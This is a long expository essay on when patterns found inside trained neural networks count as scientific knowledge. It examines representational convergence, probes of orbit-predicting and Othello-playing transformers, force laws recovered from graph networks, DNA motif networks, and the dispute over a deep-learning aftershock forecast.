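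The surviving agreement may extend beyond small neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier local and global measures differed in more than scale. The local measure compared only which items were related, while the global measures also depended on numerical distances. They therefore built a global measure that compares only which examples are linked. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the examples (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also survived calibration and generally grew with ability. When they also required the links' lengths to match, the agreement weakened and its growth flattened out.

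These corrections probably don't overturn the result for scientific models. Edamadaka and colleagues mainly used a neighbour-based measure, compared only last layers, and had 50,000 structures from most of their datasets, which should keep both kinds of inflation small. But the corrections limit what convergence can support. Good networks might agree that sodium is closer to potassium than to gold, but not that it is twice as far from gold as from potassium.

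Similarity between whole layers also doesn't show that a particular pattern in one network has a counterpart in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fitted a map from one model's activations to another's, then scrambled it with a random rotation. The scrambled map predicted the second model's activations worse than guessing their average, but the CKA score stayed exactly the same because it depends only on the two layers. In tests on ESM-2, a language model for proteins, a check that required either good reconstruction or a high CKA score accepted 12 of 15 deliberately bad maps. Interventions, which tested whether a change in one model had the matching effect when the map carried it over to the other, caught all of them. The chemist would therefore have to look for her family in the second network itself.

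### Shared causes of agreement

Agreement among networks is good evidence about the world only if they have no other reason to agree. Suppose a network has an 80% chance of showing the chemist's family if the family is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. If ten independent networks all showed it, the odds that the family is real would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But networks trained on the same database may all show the family or all miss it. In that case, ten networks provide no more evidence than one, and the odds only double.

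The results for scientific models suggest that this is a serious problem. On materials like those in their training data, models that shared a dataset resembled each other more than models that shared a design. For example, Edamadaka and colleagues found that eSEN models resembled models of a different design trained on the same data more than they resembled eSEN models trained on other data.

On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the pattern reversed, and models with the same design clustered together. Nearly all the models predicted poorly on these molecules, yet their layers contained almost the same information because they had all failed to capture the same information.

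Even different datasets can share a source of error. Almost all the materials models in the study learned from energies calculated with the same DFT approximation, PBE, or a closely related one. If that approximation is wrong about some family of compounds, the models could converge on the same error.

Shared learning biases are harder to remove. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists a bias towards simple solutions among the proposed explanations of convergence. This bias leads networks towards the truth if the truth is simple, but otherwise it may lead them all to the same simple falsehood. Huh and colleagues appeal to the idea that the fundamental laws of nature are simple, which is reasonable for physics but much less so for hospital records. Similar networks can also share an artefact, such as the folds that Freeborn's network put into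 a smooth landscape.

There is also a philosophical objection, which would apply even if the networks were independent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment doesn't determine what the aligned states are about. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a mental state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. Its causes alone don't settle whether it stands for dogs and is sometimes wrong, or stands for "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always right. Finding the same state in a second person wouldn't settle it either. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, which similarity scores don't measure.

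This is a good objection to using convergence as a ground for content. It is weaker at the truth step, where a scientist may be satisfied to learn that there is something in the world worth looking for. Convergence can support that conclusion if the networks have little else in common. If one network trained on DFT energies and another of a different design trained on laboratory measurements both grouped the same unfamiliar elements, a DFT error would be an unlikely explanation for the shared grouping.

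### Known and unknown features

Requiring independent grounds seems to create a dilemma. When a pattern matches a known feature, prior knowledge supports the interpretation, but the scientist learns nothing new about the world. A pattern that matches nothing known might be a discovery, but prior knowledge can't support that interpretation.

Posner and colleagues describe work that used sparse autoencoders to find features in protein models that matched binding sites and structural motifs biologists already knew about. But they also cite a study of single-cell models in which the patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others.

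Prior support comes in degrees, so the dilemma is less sharp than it looks. Suppose the chemist's family is so strange that she gives it a 1% chance instead of 10%. The pattern, with the controls that cut false positives to 5%, raises this to 14%. One successful laboratory test with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to 62%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. With almost no prior support, she therefore needs roughly one extra good experiment.

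A known feature can also lead to new knowledge about particular cases. If a feature reliably marks binding sites and is active on a protein that nobody has studied, it predicts a binding site there, and a biologist can test that prediction.

But the most important use of known features is to calibrate the method. The chemist's calculation needed the rate at which real families show up in the layer and the rate at which false ones do. She can estimate both by testing her method on known and random groupings. If it finds 16 of 20 groupings that chemists already recognise and 5 of 100 random ones, her estimates are the 80% and 5% used in the calculation.

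*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses an example from physics to show that calibration needs false cases as well as true ones. Scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables that predict their own future values. A simplification that turns every state into zero predicts perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contained no information about any of them. A second test checked whether the simplified variables preserved quantities the researchers had chosen beforehand. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together accepted all 24 correct simplifications and rejected all 72 false ones.

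The same study shows that good results in some cases may not extend to others. When the program had to estimate the simplifications from data, the tests accepted only 17 of 24. On the 129 chaotic systems, which the team hadn't designed, it found no useful simplification that passed.

The chemist's record could mislead her in the same way. Chemists recognised the known groupings partly because they are obvious, so her method may find a subtle family only 40% of the time. With a prior of 10%, the probability that a pattern passing her controls reflects a real family would then be 47% instead of 64%. She may also have adjusted the method until it found the groupings she knew, in which case she should test it on groupings she had set aside. Random groupings are also too easy to reject, because the most worrying false family is one that a DFT error created. A better set of false cases would include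 groups of elements for which chemists already know that DFT goes wrong. If her method accepts those as readily as the halogens, a pattern in layer 5 gives her no reason to favour a new chemical family over an error in the calculations.

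## Tests on systems whose laws are known

The chemist has to test her method on cases with known answers to learn how often it finds false families. Simulated physics and board games provide many such cases. Researchers know the rules that generate the data, so they can check directly whether a pattern matches a real feature of the target (the truth step).

### Good orbits and bad forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His description predicted their positions very well but didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitational force that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned that law.

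Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A rule that leaves every planet where it was would also score well on this measure, because planets move little between observations, but its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times the network's.

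The team then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = G m_1 m_2 / r²

Here m_1 and m_2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our solar system, the team supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression* to search automatically for a short formula that fit its predictions. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m_1)), which doesn't include the distance.

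As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law all five times, so a learner that used the right quantities could have passed the test.

The search could use only sums, products, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, and it always returns a formula, even if none fits well. A cosine of a cosine mostly means that no sensible short formula fitted the predictions, and it isn't evidence that the network contains five strange laws of gravity.

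The comparison is also a little unfair to the network. A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the orbit, whereas the simple method had it as an input. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression still didn't find Newton's law, so the missing masses probably don't fully explain the failure.

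### The inductive bias probe

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues' *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network generalises according to the true state of the system. Despite its name, it doesn't read the network's activations.

Their simplest example is a walker on a row of five squares, who starts on square 1 and can step left, step right or stay put. The state is the walker's current square. "Right, left, right" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The team first trained a network to predict legal steps. They then labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences, and had it label new ones. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores:

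respecting states = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different states)

A network that tracks the square should give the same label to two sequences that end on square 2. When two sequences end on different squares, its labels should match only about half the time, because the team assigned the labels at random. Neither test is enough by itself, since a network that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any squares. The team rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

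Every network trained on the five-square walk predicted legal steps perfectly, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were generally higher with fewer squares.

The state of an orbit is continuous, so for the orbit network the team replaced the labels with linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. They compared the network's predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

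Another test used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flipping their opponent's discs. All five kinds of network were trained on 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves, and chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. But the transformer trained on these games scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while a transformer that had seen no games before fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84.

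Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks keep only enough information about the board to work out the legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the trained transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the team fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, the network often got some discs wrong but still got the legal moves right.

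### Looking inside Othello networks

The probe tests how a network behaves after further training, so a network could score poorly even if its hidden layers held a perfect copy of the board. If it stored each square separately, it might give similar labels to boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its score for distinguishing boards. If it also stored the order of the moves, it might give different labels to two games that reached the same board, which would lower its score for respecting boards.

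Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the trained transformer did hold useful information about the board. They fine-tuned networks to identify which player had more discs at each point in a game. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that hadn't. Across the different kinds of network, better probe scores went with better results on tasks like this. But for the transformer, training on games greatly improved results on the disc-counting task without improving the probe score.

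The team had fair reasons for not looking inside. Large networks are hard to understand, and an account of their internals may not predict how they behave on new data. Also, when several descriptions of the state can be recovered from the activations, an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses. Still, other researchers have looked inside Othello networks and found a representation of the board.

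In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Probes recovered the board from its activations, and nonlinear probes did better than linear ones. When the team changed the activations to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit it in some cases.

Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler code, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked when the squares were labelled this way, and a linear change to the activations was enough to alter the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,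 Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

These studies support the detection, use and content steps, and the rules of Othello settle the truth step. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the resulting view, which is that the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues cite other work that describes the network's computations as a "bag of heuristics". The two descriptions are compatible, since a network could use many separate rules of thumb to work out the contents of each square.

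A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT could have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple code for the board. Researchers found better labels because they knew the game and could try other ways of describing the same position.

Failing Vafa and colleagues' test is therefore a reason to doubt that a network will work well on new problems, but it is weak evidence about what a careful search of the network's layers would find.

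### Two internal accounts of the same orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit network in *From Kepler to Newton*. They describe Vafa and colleagues' earlier result as a failure of forces to emerge in the network's internal representations, although the earlier tests hadn't examined them.

The analysis started with the 7,000 bins for each coordinate. The network gives each bin a vector of 768 numbers, which is random before training, so neighbouring bins start out unrelated. In the trained network, the best linear direction through these vectors had an R² of about 0.86 with the true coordinate, so it accounted for about 86% of the variation. Because the bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the typical error was still about 11 units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit plotted along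 the best directions for the two coordinates appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the network needs accurate distances to calculate forces. That seems too strong, because the network must distinguish positions quite precisely to predict orbits so well, and they admit that it could store its map nonlinearly.

They proposed three additions, which they call inductive biases because each makes the network more likely to learn in a particular way.

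- **Spatial smoothness.** Use continuous coordinates, or at least fewer bins, so that nearby positions look similar from the start. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.
- **Spatial stability.** Add random noise to past positions during training. Without it, small errors in continuous coordinates build up and can send a predicted planet into the sun. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.
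- **Temporal locality.** Limit the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can see.

They tested the third idea on simplified data, with one planet moving around a fixed sun. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network given only the last two positions already has the first two terms but still needs the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network given 100 positions can instead work out the shape of the ellipse and predict the next position along it.

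Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover either the force or the ellipse's parameters, such as its length and width, and reported the best result from any layer:

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for forces | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² for ellipse parameters | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Prediction error | Higher | Lower |

Training on the same orbits therefore produced two different internal accounts, with a gradual change from one to the other as the context grew. The network with the longer context predicted more accurately, so this isn't a clean case of underdetermination. Liu and colleagues think it was more accurate because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. A scientist who chose between the networks by accuracy alone would have chosen Kepler's account over Newton's.

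Both accounts are true of these orbits, since a single planet attracted by a fixed sun moves in an ellipse. They differ in what they explain. If a second heavy planet came close, the first would leave its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply to both planets. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the shorter context would therefore perform better in unfamiliar situations, but don't test this.

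Their evidence also comes only from linear probes, which can detect a quantity in a network but can't show that the network uses it. An R² of 0.9 is far from zero, so each network seems to contain much of both accounts. It would help to change the force in the hidden layer and see whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly. It would also help to run Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe on the network with the shorter context.

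### Messages that have to be forces

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) recovered force laws from *graph networks*, whose design resembles mechanics. For each pair of particles, one small network (the edge function) calculates a list of numbers called a "message". The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second small network (the node function) turns the total into the particle's acceleration.

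Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof that these messages must be a transformation of the true forces. Suppose a particle receives messages e_1 and e_2 from two others, which exert forces f_1 and f_2 on it. Ignore its mass and call the node function φ. If the network always predicts perfectly, it must be right when both of the other particles are present:

φ(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2

It must also be right when only one of them is present:

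φ(e_1) = f_1 and φ(e_2) = f_2

Putting these together gives:

φ(e_1 + e_2) = φ(e_1) + φ(e_2)

A node function φ that always satisfies this equation must be linear, at least for a given receiving particle. If φ is also invertible and a message has as many components as a force, then each message is the true force transformed by φ⁻¹, which is a linear transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale.

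This is a good example of an architectural ground, because a researcher can know what the messages stand for before looking at them. But it assumes that forces add up and that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Cranmer and colleagues simulated only four or eight particles at a time. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the work, found that the networks generalised better to systems with more bodies than they had trained on, which gives the second assumption some support.

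The researcher also has to know how many components the forces have. If a message has spare components, the network can put anything in them, as long as the node function ignores it. Cranmer and colleagues compared four designs to see how much this matters. The standard one had 100 components per message. The "bottleneck" had two or three, matching the dimensions of the simulated space. The other two started with 100 and added a penalty. The L1 penalty pushed unnecessary components towards zero, and the KL penalty pushed them towards random noise.

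They took the most variable message components and measured how well a linear combination of the true forces fitted them. The table shows how many of eight simulated systems had a fit with an R² above 0.9, and what happened with charged particles in three dimensions:

| Design | Systems with a close match to the forces | Prediction error for charged particles | R² for charged particles |
|---|---|---|---|
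| Standard | 0 of 8 | 1.2 | 0.013 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| KL penalty | 0 of 8 | 4.2 | 0.425 |

Someone who read the L1 network's messages as forces would have been right for six systems and wrong for two. This error rate can be measured only on systems whose laws are known. Prediction error wouldn't have revealed the mistakes, since the L1 network made the best predictions for charged particles in three dimensions, where its messages hardly matched the forces.

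When the messages did match, symbolic regression could often recover the law. For particles joined by springs with a natural length of 1, it found that one message component was approximately:

(0.60 Δx + 1.36 Δy)(1 − 1/r)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles. The first bracket mixes the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, as the proof allows. The second is zero when r is 1, as it should be for a spring at its natural length.

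Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a problem whose answer nobody knew. In a simulation of dark matter, they predicted how much extra matter surrounds each clump, using the properties of nearby clumps. Their formula had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They also tested the method with the densest regions left out of training. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 in those regions, while the extracted formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

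That is impressive evidence that the formula captures a regularity. But it has seven adjustable constants, and Cranmer and colleagues say it is unclear what some of its differences from the hand-designed formula mean. They could only test its predictions, because they had no known law to compare it with, as they had for the springs.

### Recovering Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used a graph network to recover Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. They built much of Newtonian mechanics into the network. The forces between two bodies are always equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. Each body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by a learned number, which makes that number a mass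 by Newton's second law. The team also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would treat all directions alike, and used logarithms to handle the wide range of distances.

The network wasn't given the masses, the gravitational constant or the way that force depends on distance. Symbolic regression tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. This formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

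The learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average. After the team replaced the edge function with Newton's formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were generally for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as small moons. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so it can be estimated only from the body's pull on others. Vafa and colleagues' network had the same problem with the masses of light planets.

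Lemos and colleagues took their NASA positions from an ephemeris, a table of positions that NASA calculates by fitting a model of gravity to observations. The data therefore already followed Newton's law very closely, although they call their result a discovery from real observations. They do acknowledge that they could recover the law only because they built in prior knowledge such as Newton's second and third laws.

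This makes the contrast with the transformer less surprising. The graph network had a part reserved for forces, and the team only had to find out what function that part had learned. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had no such part, and they applied symbolic regression to its predictions after fine-tuning, not to anything internal. The two results are compatible, and neither shows whether a detailed search of the transformer would have found anything like a force.

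### Whole and partial DNA motifs

A network's design can also determine which patterns it learns, even when its builders don't reserve a place for them. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) made artificial DNA sequences 200 letters long and planted one to five *motifs* from a set of 12 in each. Motifs are short patterns that particular proteins recognise. They then trained convolutional networks to identify which motifs were present. Because Koo and Eddy knew the planted motifs, they could compare the networks' filters with them.

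In one study, the amount of max-pooling affected whether a filter in the first layer learned a whole motif or only part of one. If the network pools over two neighbouring positions, the next layer still receives the rough location of each short pattern. For the motif CACGTG, one filter can therefore detect CAC, another can detect GTG, and the next layer can detect when the two are adjacent. If the network pools over 25 positions, the next layer can't distinguish halves that were touching from halves that were ten letters apart, so the first layer has to detect the whole motif.

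A biologist who reads first-layer filters as binding patterns could be right about one network and wrong about another trained on the same DNA. A filter for CAC would be a real part of how a network works, but the biologist would be wrong to conclude from it that a protein recognises CAC alone.

### Whether structure has to come from training

Posner and colleagues want researchers to encourage explanatory structure during training. They cite the orbit study as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, and conclude that "explanatory organisation cannot simply be extracted after training".

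Posner and colleagues propose mechanistic world models, in which each reusable mechanism would have typed slots and the network would learn which variables go in them. For example, a mechanism for gravity might have slots for two masses and a distance. It could explain both the Sun's pull on Mars and the Earth's pull on the Moon, with different variables in the slots. Training would minimise prediction error plus two penalties, one for complicated variables and mechanisms and one for failing to reuse mechanisms across systems. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does all of this.

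The tests support a weaker version of their claim. Cranmer and colleagues' standard network predicted about as well as the one with a bottleneck, but only the bottleneck network had messages that were easy to read as forces. Context length and pooling also changed what researchers found inside a network. Training choices affect how easy a network is to interpret, and sometimes which account of the target it contains.

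Othello-GPT is a good counterexample to the strong version. Its designers trained an ordinary transformer to predict legal moves and did nothing to encourage it to model the board, yet researchers later extracted a board model and used it to change the network's predictions. Posner and colleagues could correctly reply that a board position is a state, not a mechanism, but finding the right variables is a large part of what they want their models to do.

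The orbit study is also weaker evidence than the researchers who cite it suggest, because it tested what the transformer did after fine-tuning, not what its layers contained. These researchers concede that large enough predictive networks might eventually develop explanatory structure without special encouragement.

Encouraging simplicity, as recommended, can also fail. With an L1 penalty, which is a basic way to do this, the network made good predictions for charged particles, but its messages didn't match the forces. The bottleneck did better, but it required knowing how many components a force has.

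The other successful designs also depended on knowing something about the answer. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that the next position in Newtonian mechanics depends only on the last two. Under the same limit, a network trained on hospital records would receive only a patient's two most recent visits. It could then attribute a high risk of pneumonia to a recent cough when the cause was lung damage from an infection ten years earlier. The hidden layers might contain a simple mechanism linking the cough to the risk, but the limit on context would have ruled out the correct explanation before training began.

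## Cases from seismology, genomics and medicine

Unlike researchers who use simulated orbits or Othello, working scientists who interpret a network usually can't look up the law behind their data. They can still check whether a much simpler model performs as well as the network, and some can run an experiment. Seismologists compared models this way in a dispute about aftershocks, and biologists tested a network's rules for DNA by editing the DNA of living cells.

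### Where aftershocks strike

A large earthquake, or mainshock, changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and smaller earthquakes called aftershocks follow. Seismologists have good empirical laws for how quickly aftershocks die away, but they find it harder to explain where aftershocks happen. The best-known theory uses the *Coulomb failure stress change*:

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ

Here Δτ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress across the fault (positive when it pulls the sides apart), and μ measures friction. Aftershocks should be more likely where ΔCFS is positive and less likely where it is negative. Seismologists call the negative areas stress shadows.

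DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network on 199 reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the rock around each fault into cubes with 5-kilometre sides and recorded which cubes had an aftershock within a year. For each cube, the network received the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change, along with the negatives of those absolute values. It had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

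The team tested the network on about a quarter of the mainshocks, which they had kept out of training. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random cube with an aftershock gets a higher score than a random cube without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.849 and the Coulomb theory 0.583. Most of the positive predictions from both were still wrong. Aftershocks occurred in only 6% of the cubes where the network gave a probability above one half, and in 3% of the cubes where the Coulomb theory predicted them.

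To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues gave it an imaginary earthquake, with one metre of slip along a straight fault 60 kilometres long. They compared its map of predicted aftershocks with maps of 40 simpler quantities. Three of these each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's map:

- the maximum change in shear stress
- the von Mises yield criterion, a combined measure of how strongly stress distorts a material
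- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components.

They concluded that their approach "identifies physical quantities that may control earthquake triggering".

This is a world-directed interpretation, but DeVries and colleagues drew it from the network's predictions and made no claim about its hidden layers. Most of Duede's argument therefore doesn't apply to it, though the interpretation still had problems.

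### A model with two parameters

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the whole network with a single unit. It takes one stress measure x, such as the sum of the absolute values, and has two adjustable parameters:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_0 + β_1 log x))

This model's AUC was 0.85, the same as the network's. Mignan and Broccardo also point out that the group behind the network had published AUCs of about 0.85 for the same stress measures in 2017, a year before the deep learning paper.

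They then dropped stress altogether and used only the distance r from a cube to the fault and the fault's average slip d, both in metres. The fitted model was:

log-odds = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

Its AUC was 0.86. Multiplying the distance by ten divides the odds by about ten, and multiplying the slip by ten roughly triples them, so the model is very close to:

odds = 26,000 × √d / r

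With one metre of slip, the predicted odds are even at about 26 kilometres from the fault. (Such odds are much too high to take literally, because only 5.4% of the cubes with a predicted probability above one half had aftershocks. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cubes.)

Mignan and Broccardo published their criticism in *Nature* as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Brendan Meade, one of the network's developers, replied that it contained nothing new. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), he said the original paper had already presented the close match with simpler models as a core result.

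The original paper's results support Meade's point about the stress measures. The maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises criterion each had an AUC of about 0.847, against 0.849 for the network. In a version of the test that left out the deepest rock, both measures did slightly better than the network, with about 0.838 against 0.833. A careful reader of the paper could have seen that the network added almost nothing to the forecast's accuracy.

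His reply doesn't address the model based on distance and slip, which is a bigger problem for the physical interpretation. If a model with no stress in it forecasts aftershocks at least as well, the network's forecasts are no evidence that these stress measures control earthquakes. The two kinds of model use overlapping information because DeVries and colleagues calculated the stress in each cube from the fault's position and slip. Stress generally fades with distance and grows with slip, so a network trained on stress could do well by learning little more than which cubes were close to a fault that had slipped a lot.

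DeVries and colleagues had included distance to the fault among their 40 quantities, and it wasn't one of the three that matched the network's map most closely. This was good evidence that the map followed stress more closely than distance, but it was evidence only about the network. Distance and slip predicted real aftershocks just as well.

Mignan and Broccardo prefer their model partly because it relies on measurements, whereas calculating stress requires assumptions about the rock, such as its stiffness. This difference is a matter of degree, since a fault's slip also has to be inferred. Their better argument is that the simpler model fits what seismologists already knew. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), Mignan explains that seismologists had long accepted that aftershock density falls off as a power of the distance from the mainshock.

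### Inputs without signs

DeVries and colleagues' network also predicted a raised risk within about 10 kilometres of the fault in every direction, which they said was inconsistent with well-defined stress shadows next to the mainshock.

But the network had no direct way to tell a shadow from its opposite. Suppose one cube has stress changes (s_1, …, s_6) and another has (−s_1, …, −s_6). The sizes are the same, so the network receives the same 12 inputs for both cubes and must make the same prediction. The Coulomb theory makes opposite predictions for them, because reversing every stress change also reverses the sign of ΔCFS. In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), Mignan and Broccardo argue that these inputs made an all-round pattern inevitable.

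The researchers removed the signs before training, so the absence of shadows in the network's map is very weak evidence about whether the rock has shadows. This seems the most serious criticism of the interpretation, because it would apply even if the network had beaten every simpler model.

The Coulomb theory's low score doesn't depend on the network, and it is evidence against the version of the theory that DeVries and colleagues tested. Mignan thinks the theory's AUC could rise to about 0.85 if one assumes that the mainshock relieves all the stress in the region, though he calls this speculation. Under that assumption, the Coulomb change would be positive all around the fault, where aftershocks are most common.

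### Leakage and weak baselines

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, raised another objection, that information about the test cases might have gotten into training, a problem called *data leakage*. He reports in his repository, *aftershocks issues*, that the network scored higher on the test earthquakes than on the training ones, which is unusual. He also got similar results with only 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million.

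The high test score could have arisen without a data leak, because the test set may just have contained easier earthquakes. The network's AUC varied a lot between earthquakes, from 0.765 for Chi-Chi in Taiwan to 0.956 for Kobe in Japan. DeVries and colleagues also split the data by mainshock, which rules out the most obvious kind of leak, although two large earthquakes close together could still share aftershocks. Shah's result with 1,500 rows is more informative, because it is what one would expect if the pattern is as simple as Mignan and Broccardo say.

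*Nature* decided not to correct the paper. Shah recounts in *Stand Up for Best Practices* that the journal told him DeVries and colleagues mainly wanted to "extract insight into the natural world" and were less concerned with the details of the algorithm. That is a poor reason to dismiss such an objection, since researchers can't use a network's success as evidence about earthquakes if it does well only because of a leak.

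A weak baseline can also make a network seem to have found something. Mignan and Broccardo discuss a network by Huang and colleagues (2018) that used maps of recent earthquakes in Taiwan to predict whether one of magnitude 6 or more would follow within 30 days. Its R-score was 0.303, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with at most 0.065 on randomised earthquake records. The difference could suggest that the network had found warning signs in the maps.

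Mignan and Broccardo simulated earthquakes that had no such warning signs, then made forecasts using only the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of large earthquakes to the number of small ones. Their best R-score was 0.67. This shows that a network could score well above randomised data by learning how active a region is. They used different magnitudes and time windows from Huang and colleagues, so the result doesn't refute that work, as Mignan and Broccardo acknowledge.

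Deep learning has had more success with earthquakes since then. Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike* quotes a *Nature* report on three networks that forecast earthquakes better than a conventional model, although only in limited situations. A better forecast would still not show which physical quantity controls the aftershocks.

The work of DeVries and colleagues supports the first four of the five steps, but not the last, explanation. They detected a pattern in the network's output and described it well. The content step was easy because the inputs were stresses. The pattern is also true of the world, since aftershocks do cluster around the fault, but seismologists knew that before anyone trained the network.

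### Spacing rules in DNA

*Transcription factors* are proteins that attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. Each one recognises a short DNA pattern called a motif. The same motif occurs in many places, and whether a factor binds at a given one can depend on which other motifs are nearby and how far away they are. Biologists would like to know the rules that determine where factors bind.

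In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), Avsec, Weilert and colleagues trained a convolutional network called BPNet to predict transcription factor binding from DNA sequence. They measured how much of four factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, was bound at every letter of 147,974 stretches of DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. Each stretch was 1,000 letters long. They left out pooling so the network kept track of exact positions, and they gave it a control measurement as an extra input to keep it from learning the experiment's biases.

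Avsec and colleagues tested BPNet on chromosomes held out of training. It predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment would. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a stretch of DNA. Its predictions correlated with the measured totals at 0.62, while repeat experiments correlated with each other at 0.94. They had expected this, because the total may depend on information the network wasn't given, such as how tightly the cell has packed the DNA. These results therefore give more reason to trust what BPNet implies about where factors bind than about how much they bind.

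To find motifs, the team traced each prediction back through the network and scored each letter of the input by how much it contributed. They then grouped similar high-scoring stretches into 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from *retrotransposons*, pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome.

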